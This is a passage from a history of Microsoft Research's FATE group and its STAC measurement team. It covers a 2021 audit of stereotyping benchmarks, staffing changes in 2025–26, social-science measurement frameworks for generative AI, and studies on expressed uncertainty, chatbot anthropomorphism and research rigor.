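Blodgett and Olteanu, both in the Montreal branch, wrote the next paper, *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), with Wallach in New York and two other colleagues, Gilsinia Lopez and Robert Sim. The 2020 survey had looked at what researchers said they were measuring. The new paper examined four *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test items, used to measure stereotyping in language software.

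Two of the benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, test language models, which estimate how likely a piece of text is. Crowdworkers wrote most of the items. A typical item has two nearly identical sentences, say one that calls women bad drivers and one that calls men bad drivers. If the model rates the first as more likely, it has preferred the stereotype. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 such pairs, and its score is simple:

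score = pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype ÷ all pairs

A score of 50% is supposed to mean that the model has no preference. The other two benchmarks, WinoBias and Winogender, test whether a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence about a physician and a secretary, for instance, a program might link "he" to the physician but not "she" in the same position.

Blodgett and colleagues borrowed a method from the social sciences called *measurement modelling*. Nobody can observe stereotyping directly, so a test has to define what counts as a stereotype and why it is harmful, then translate that concept into test items. The researchers went through the items and listed the ways each step had failed.

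The paper takes its title from an item about Norwegian salmon. If a model rates "Norwegian salmon" as more likely than the same phrase with another nationality, it has learned that Norway exports a great deal of salmon. It is difficult to say which group this demeans, or which phrase a model without the supposed bias should rate as more likely. The item fails a basic requirement because it contains no harmful stereotype.

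Other items had a real stereotype but a poor comparison. Some sentence pairs differed in more than one way, so a gap in likelihood could have come from any of the differences. Others compared groups that are not alternatives to each other, such as a nationality and a race, or contained bad grammar.

In the best of the four benchmarks, 58% of the tests were free of such problems. In the worst, none were.

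Bad items can push a score in either direction. Suppose that 60% of a benchmark's pairs are sound and that a model picks the stereotype in 70% of these. If the other 40% are meaningless and the model picks at random on them, its total is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62%, and it looks less biased than it is. Now suppose that a second model picks at random on the sound pairs, and that the bad pairs are all like the salmon example, so the model always picks the phrase counted as the stereotype because it is more common. Its total is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70%, which is worse than the biased model's score even though the second model has no stereotypes.

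The paper's percentages do not measure how far off real scores were, because a grammatical slip counts as a problem just as a meaningless comparison does. The benchmarks could still serve as a rough way to compare two models if the bad items affected both equally, but nobody had shown that they did. The CrowS-Pairs team accepted the criticism and later put a notice on the data set's page, warning that it may not be a good indicator of social bias in language models.

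### The branch in 2026

By the end of 2025 the branch was small but active. On 28 December its Microsoft Research people page listed only Blodgett and Olteanu. In October both were on the programme of a workshop that Microsoft Research (2025) organised with Mila at the Montreal lab, with FATE as one of its three themes. Microsoft's advertisement *Research Intern* (2025), posted on 3 December, offered doctoral and law students 12-week internships with the branch, on topics including responsible language technologies, making AI easier to explain, and preserving human agency. These internships usually start in summer, so Microsoft was apparently still planning for the branch's next year.

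Blodgett left within the next few months. The FATE people page still listed both researchers on 22 February 2026, but by 2 April Blodgett's personal website described the Microsoft job in the past tense. The website is better evidence than a staff list, though it doesn't give a date or reason for the departure. In November, Mila's page on Blodgett listed Blodgett as an independent visiting researcher.

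Olteanu's position is less clear. When Microsoft Research revised the FATE page on 6 May, the page's list of researchers included neither Olteanu nor Blodgett, but on 27 November Mila still listed Olteanu as a principal researcher at Microsoft and a member of the Montreal team. Olteanu may have left Microsoft, moved to another team there, or only been omitted from the list. Mila's update to Blodgett's entry is weak evidence that it keeps such pages current, because Blodgett had taken up a position at the institute, which gave Mila a reason to update that entry.

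It is also uncertain whether the branch still exists as a separate group. By 11 November its old web address led to Microsoft Research's general FATE page. The Montreal lab itself was still there, since the page of another of its teams, Microsoft Research's *Robust, adaptive, modular ML*, had its own staff list in July. In April 2026 the lab's main page (Microsoft Research, 2017) still named FATE as one of the lab's three research areas, and the May version of the FATE page was still linked to both Montreal and New York. One person, the programme manager Darya Moldavskaya, was on the staff lists of both FATE and the Montreal lab.

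Microsoft does not appear to have announced a closure. The missing page is consistent with a closure, but also with a decision to stop keeping a separate page for a team of one or two people.

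## The move to generative AI, 2022–2026

Most of the fairness methods that the New York group had built by 2021 were for systems with a short list of possible answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. A chatbot asked for a story about a nurse can write almost anything, and there is no correct story to compare it with. The story can also stereotype women regardless of who the user is, so comparing error rates for male and female users would not detect the problem.

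In *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, a feature article for Microsoft's website, Ray (2024) reported how large language models had changed Wallach's work. Wallach's early tests checked whether a program had found the cats in an image or transcribed the exact words someone spoke. Wallach later had to measure "fuzzy human concepts" such as fairness and psychological safety.

### A measurement team beside FATE

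In 2022 Wallach founded the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC) in the New York lab. According to Microsoft Research's *STAC*, the team focuses on measuring the risks, capabilities and other properties of AI systems, and applies its research through partnerships within Microsoft. FATE studies the effects of AI on society more broadly and has no comparable duty to test products.

STAC's staff also differ from FATE's. In February 2026 Microsoft Research listed ten STAC members: Wallach, seven applied scientists, a linguist and a programme manager. FATE's list that month had no applied scientists or linguists. But Wallach and the programme manager, Matthew Vogel, were on both lists, and five of STAC's six named collaborators were FATE researchers. The sixth was Sarah Bird, who had worked on FATE's first project and was now Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI.

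Ray's article describes how the work of Wallach's team reaches products, though it does not use the name STAC. The process starts with a possible risk reported by customers, researchers, product teams or Microsoft's "red team", which attacks the company's own systems to find faults. Wallach's team defines the risk, labels a sample of the system's responses and scores them. Other teams then develop a fix, and Wallach's team measures again to see if it worked. In 2023 Wallach's team applied this process to portrayals of disabled people, working with Microsoft's accessibility staff and community leaders to establish what a fair portrayal would be.

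The scores help Microsoft's leaders decide "if and when a system is ready for deployment", as Ray put it. The article is company publicity and gives no example of a release delayed by a bad score, so it is hard to tell how much the scores affect these decisions.

Microsoft also sells this kind of testing. Wallach's team helped develop the safety evaluations in Azure AI Studio, a service for companies that build their own chatbots. One AI model simulates a user who is, for example, trying to get sexual content out of the chatbot. A model then rates the replies against written guidelines, and the tool combines the ratings into an overall score. This is much cheaper than having people read every reply, but a model can misapply the guidelines in the same way thousands of times. Bird said, for this reason, experts regularly audit the ratings.

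In March 2023, Microsoft laid off all of its Ethics and Society team, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. This AI ethics team was part of the company's artificial intelligence organisation and was separate from FATE and STAC. It had helped product developers apply Microsoft's general principles, and had already shrunk from 30 people to seven, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*. Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" in a statement that Meyer (2023) quoted in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*.

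Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, but current and former employees told Platformer that nobody was now dedicated to applying those rules to product design. STAC could only partly fill this gap, because a team can't score a system's responses until the system is running.

### Measuring stereotyping in four steps

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) set out the theory behind this kind of testing in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. Seventeen of the twenty authors were at Microsoft Research, including members of STAC and both parts of FATE. The authors argued that AI researchers could learn from social scientists, who have spent more than fifty years measuring disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. They adapted a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published for political science in 2001. It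 has four levels: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements.

In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues applied the framework to stereotyping in an imaginary search engine, ChatSearch. The product team knows from red-teaming that ChatSearch can stereotype people, and wants to know how often it does so in ordinary use.

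The *background concept* is everything people mean by "stereotyping". They disagree, for instance, about whether a compliment or a true generalisation can be a stereotype.

The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, which ties the idea to something an observer can find in the text. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) offered one in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. In their definition, a sentence stereotypes a group if it treats the members as similar to each other and different from outsiders, and implies that the trait in question marks a genuine member. "Women are caring" would qualify, because it suggests that an uncaring woman is not quite a proper woman. The definition covers flattering and neutral stereotypes as well as hostile ones. Corvi and colleagues list four patterns to look for:

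- describing a group ("all X are Y")
- caricaturing an individual as a member of a group
- prescribing ("X should be Y")
- proscribing ("X shouldn't be Y")

The *measurement instruments* are the tools and procedures that turn the definition into numbers. The ChatSearch team might write guidelines with examples of each pattern, train people or a program to label replies, and decide how to add up the labels. The team also has to choose which replies to label. If it uses those from red-teaming, when testers were trying to provoke the system, it will greatly overestimate how often ordinary users see a stereotype.

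The *measurements* are the results. If the labellers find a stereotype in 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen replies to ordinary queries, the estimate is 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. If 10 of those 30 were compliments, a team that counted only negative stereotypes would report 2% for the same replies. Without a written definition, a reader could not tell whether a product that scored 2% was better than one that scored 3% or had only been tested against a narrower definition.

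In *Position*, the longer version for the machine learning conference ICML, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) objected that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two of the benchmarks in the 2021 audit. Both came with only a general definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who wrote the items had to rely on their own ideas, which may have conflicted.

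Separating the levels also lets more people take part. A disability campaigner may not be able to check a classifier's code but can point out that the definition omits calling disabled people "inspirational". The paper describes seven ways to check a measurement, several of which need no technical knowledge. One is to see whether a test for demeaning text gives high scores to text that is hostile but not demeaning. Another is to consider how people will use the results. A company that suppresses everything with a high score might block replies to disabled users who want help writing about their own lives.

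Wallach and colleagues expected some readers to object that current tests more or less work and that the new procedure is a lot of trouble. They answered that rough tests are no longer good enough for such widely used systems, and that writing down assumptions takes little effort if a team has already thought about them. They argued from examples but ran no experiment to show that teams using the framework produce better tests or safer products. They also acknowledged that better measurement does not automatically lead to better policy.

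The score also doesn't measure harm directly, because the labellers count sentences rather than their effects. Corvi and colleagues used speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language, to separate what a sentence does from its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and the effect is that somebody passes the salt. Similarly, a chatbot's sentence may stereotype women, and the harm is that it helps to entrench their lower status. To find out whether a chatbot discourages people from taking part in public debate, for example, researchers would probably have to study people's behaviour over time.

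### Published tests that practitioners could not use

In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues studied whether the many published tests helped people who had to evaluate real systems. Emma Harvey did the work as a Microsoft Research intern, with co-authors from STAC and both parts of FATE. They interviewed 12 practitioners in summer 2024: six from big technology companies, three from AI start-ups, two from large companies in other industries and one from a non-profit.

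The interviewees knew of many public data sets, benchmarks and tools, but no more than two of them used any given one. All 12 had rejected some because they did not fit the system being tested. One person's team needed tests for workplace situations, not casual chat. Another had examined a data set for gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable using any public benchmarks because the answers may have been in a model's training data. Even with a sound test, they might not know, as one put it, "when will this number become problematic?"

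Many therefore built private tests from their own companies' data. These may suit the product better, but outsiders can't check them. Harvey and colleagues got few responses to their invitations and warned that they can't tell from the interviews how common these problems are. Still, in 2018 Holstein and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between published methods and product teams' needs.

Writing a definition as detailed as the one for stereotyping takes experts a long time, which is one reason teams skip it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could write a first draft. The lead author, Dhruv Agarwal of Cornell, worked with STAC and FATE researchers on a standard format, the *concept specification*, which consists of sentence patterns with slots to fill. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric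 is text that refers to a *target group* and conveys a *hate expression* towards it. The specification then lists what can go in each slot, such as a religious group in the first and a slur in the second.

They produced three specifications each for hate-based rhetoric and for "digital empathy", a chatbot's apparent understanding of its user's feelings. For the direct version, they gave OpenAI's o3 model instructions and asked for a specification. For the multi-agent version, copies of the model reviewed the literature, played a panel of experts, and drafted and criticised the text. The researchers wrote the third version themselves by translating a published paper into the format. One expert per concept then spent about 15 hours scoring the three versions from 1 (worst) to 5:

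| Concept and quality | Direct | Multi-agent | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate: ease of measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hate: level of detail | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Empathy: clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Empathy: ease of measurement | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Empathy: level of detail | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The AI drafts mostly matched or beat the translated papers, but this was not hard to do because the papers were not written for this format. The drafts were often inconsistent. One defined the category "race/ethnicity" as references to groups by race and ethnicity, which doesn't help a labeller apply it. The main advantage of the multi-agent version was that people could inspect a record of how it reached its definitions.

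The researchers also labelled the same texts with each specification and measured how well one set of labels predicted another. They calculated:

score = 1 − (prediction error ÷ uncertainty in the labels)

A score of 1 means that one specification captures all the distinctions in the other, and 0 means that it captures none. The scores were between 0.35 and 0.51 for hate and between 0.12 and 0.32 for empathy. Two companies that measure their chatbots' "empathy" could therefore be measuring largely different things.

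The study is a first trial that used one expert per concept, and both experts were co-authors. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues did not test whether the specifications lead to better labels or whether practitioners would find them useful.

### How chatbots affect their users

Other FATE researchers studied what people do with a chatbot's answers. Language models often give wrong answers in fluent, confident prose, and users may believe them. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether having the system express doubt helps. Sunnie Kim, a Princeton researcher, did most of the work as a Microsoft intern. Her co-authors included Q. Vera Liao from the Montreal branch and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan from New York.

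They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and could check them in any way they liked. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on exactly half. Two groups saw an expression of doubt on half of the answers, either in the first person or in impersonal wording. These are the estimated averages:

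| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but..." on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Expressing doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure") raised accuracy by about nine percentage points compared with expressing none. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear") produced a smaller gain, which could have been due to chance. The difference in accuracy between the two wordings was not statistically significant either, so the results do not show that the first-person wording works better. The first-person wording did, however, make people less willing to use the system, which a company might see as a drawback.

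The researchers added expressions of doubt to the AI's answers at random, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. It probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that included doubt and 23% of the others. But the AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so almost any extra suspicion was useful. With a more accurate system, random doubt could lead people to reject good answers. People with no AI did at least as well as any other group, and were faster than those who saw AI answers without expressions of doubt.

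Saying "I'm not sure" also makes a program sound like a person. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), Cheng, Blodgett, Olteanu and colleagues studied how to make chatbots sound less human, because users may come to depend on them emotionally or trust them too much. They collected 700 exchanges between users and language models and asked 350 Americans to mark whatever seemed human-like in the replies, then rewrite the replies to seem less human. Each person rewrote four replies, and each reply was given to two people.

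At least one of the two found something human-like in about 80% of the replies. Besides the word "I" and claims to have feelings, they picked out politeness, unrequested detail and mistakes. From the rewrites and earlier research, Cheng and colleagues compiled 28 types of change, 13 of which they had not found in the literature. The changes include removing "I think", removing sympathy for the user and adding a statement that the writer is an AI.

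The study listed options but did not test which of them reduce harm. Some clearly failed. One participant changed a chatbot's claim that it had been "a young teenager" from 2008 to 2012 to "a young AI", which still implied that it had a childhood. Participants also disagreed about expressions of doubt. Some removed words like "maybe" on the grounds that only a mind can be unsure, while others added them to make a statement more accurate. A designer who followed the advice to remove "I" and "maybe" would delete the phrase that had helped people in the medical experiment. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since Kim and colleagues found no sign that participants rated the system as more human-like when it expressed doubt.

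### Six kinds of rigor

Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, made a more general argument about research standards. AI researchers usually call a study rigorous if it applies its mathematical and computational methods correctly, often with large benchmarks and many comparisons. Olteanu and colleagues thought this too narrow. One of their examples is research that tries to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Such a study could have faultless statistics and still be worthless. They proposed six kinds of rigor, which raise different questions about it:

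- *Epistemic:* is the background knowledge sound? The study assumes that character shows in the face, a long-debunked idea.
- *Normative:* which values shaped the work, and are they appropriate? The researchers may have cared more about speed and scale than about the people whom the software would accuse.
- *Conceptual:* what does "criminality" mean? It could be an arrest, a conviction or a supposed tendency.
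- *Methodological:* are the methods suitable, and did the researchers apply them correctly?
- *Reporting:* do the authors present their findings clearly and appropriately? A single accuracy figure would not be enough.
- *Interpretative:* do the conclusions follow? Telling police photographs from passport photographs is not the same as detecting criminals.

The argument is partly about who is responsible. Many AI researchers regard ethics as another department's job, but few would say that about rigor. Olteanu and colleagues treated baseless assumptions and vague concepts as bad science, which made avoiding them every researcher's responsibility. If "rigor" is defined too broadly, however, a dispute about values can look like a dispute about competence. They tried to limit this risk by asking researchers to state their values and assumptions openly, without prescribing which ones to hold.

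Other researchers have begun to respond. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions the six-part division as an alternative to its own three-part division (conceptual, epistemic and operational).

### From "ethical" to "responsible"

FATE's description of itself changed less than its research did. In a September 2018 copy of its web page, FATE called itself "a new group", so the text probably dates from 2017, when Microsoft Research created the page. Its stated aim was to develop techniques that were "both innovative and ethical". By 2026 Microsoft Research had changed "ethical" to "responsible".

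The new word matches the company's vocabulary, as in its Office of Responsible AI, but is vaguer about the standard the techniques must meet. Ethics is still in the group's name and among the priorities on its page. The change also can't be attributed to generative AI, because it could have happened at any time after February 2020, when a Santa Clara University library record credited to Microsoft (2020) summarised the page and "ethical" was still there.

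The group's page no longer lists data science, increasing automation or large-scale experimentation, and it has added natural language processing to AI and machine learning. The mission statement used to include the question of how AI could help people without exposing them to discrimination in "health, housing, law enforcement, and employment", according to a 2020 blog copy, *FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency, ethics) in AI*, but that question has been removed. The list of neighbouring fields no longer includes history and now includes law, anthropology and human-computer interaction. The page still does not mention generative AI.

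The research followed a similar course. Algorithms for fair yes-or-no decisions and experiments on users became less prominent, although Fairlearn continued as a community project, and representational harm became a main subject. The researchers continued to interview practitioners and study dialect. An August 2024 paper by Blodgett, Daumé, Wallach, Madaio and others examined how badly language technologies serve speakers of African American Language. Microsoft lists it among the New York lab's publications.

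### Who was left in 2026

The 2021 advertisement listed the New York group's seven members, most of whom stayed. An undated Microsoft staff list includes all seven and a new postdoc, Daricia Wilkinson. The list gives Blodgett's title as senior researcher, so it dates from between 2022 and September 2025.

By December 2025, Microsoft Research's published list of FATE members no longer included Daumé, Wilkinson or Liao, and Agathe Balayn had joined as a postdoc. Chouldechova was still listed in December but not on the updated list as of 6 February 2026. A missing name does not prove that someone left the company. A paper from May 2026 still gives Chouldechova's affiliation as Microsoft Research, though authors often keep the affiliation they had when they did the work. A transfer to STAC is unlikely, because Chouldechova was not on its list that February either.

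In May 2026, the data behind the FATE page listed eight people: Balayn, Barocas, Crawford, Wesley Deng, Dudík, Moldavskaya, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan. Deng, the only new name since February, had no job title listed. Five of the eight had been in the New York group in 2021, including Crawford and Wallach, who had founded it.
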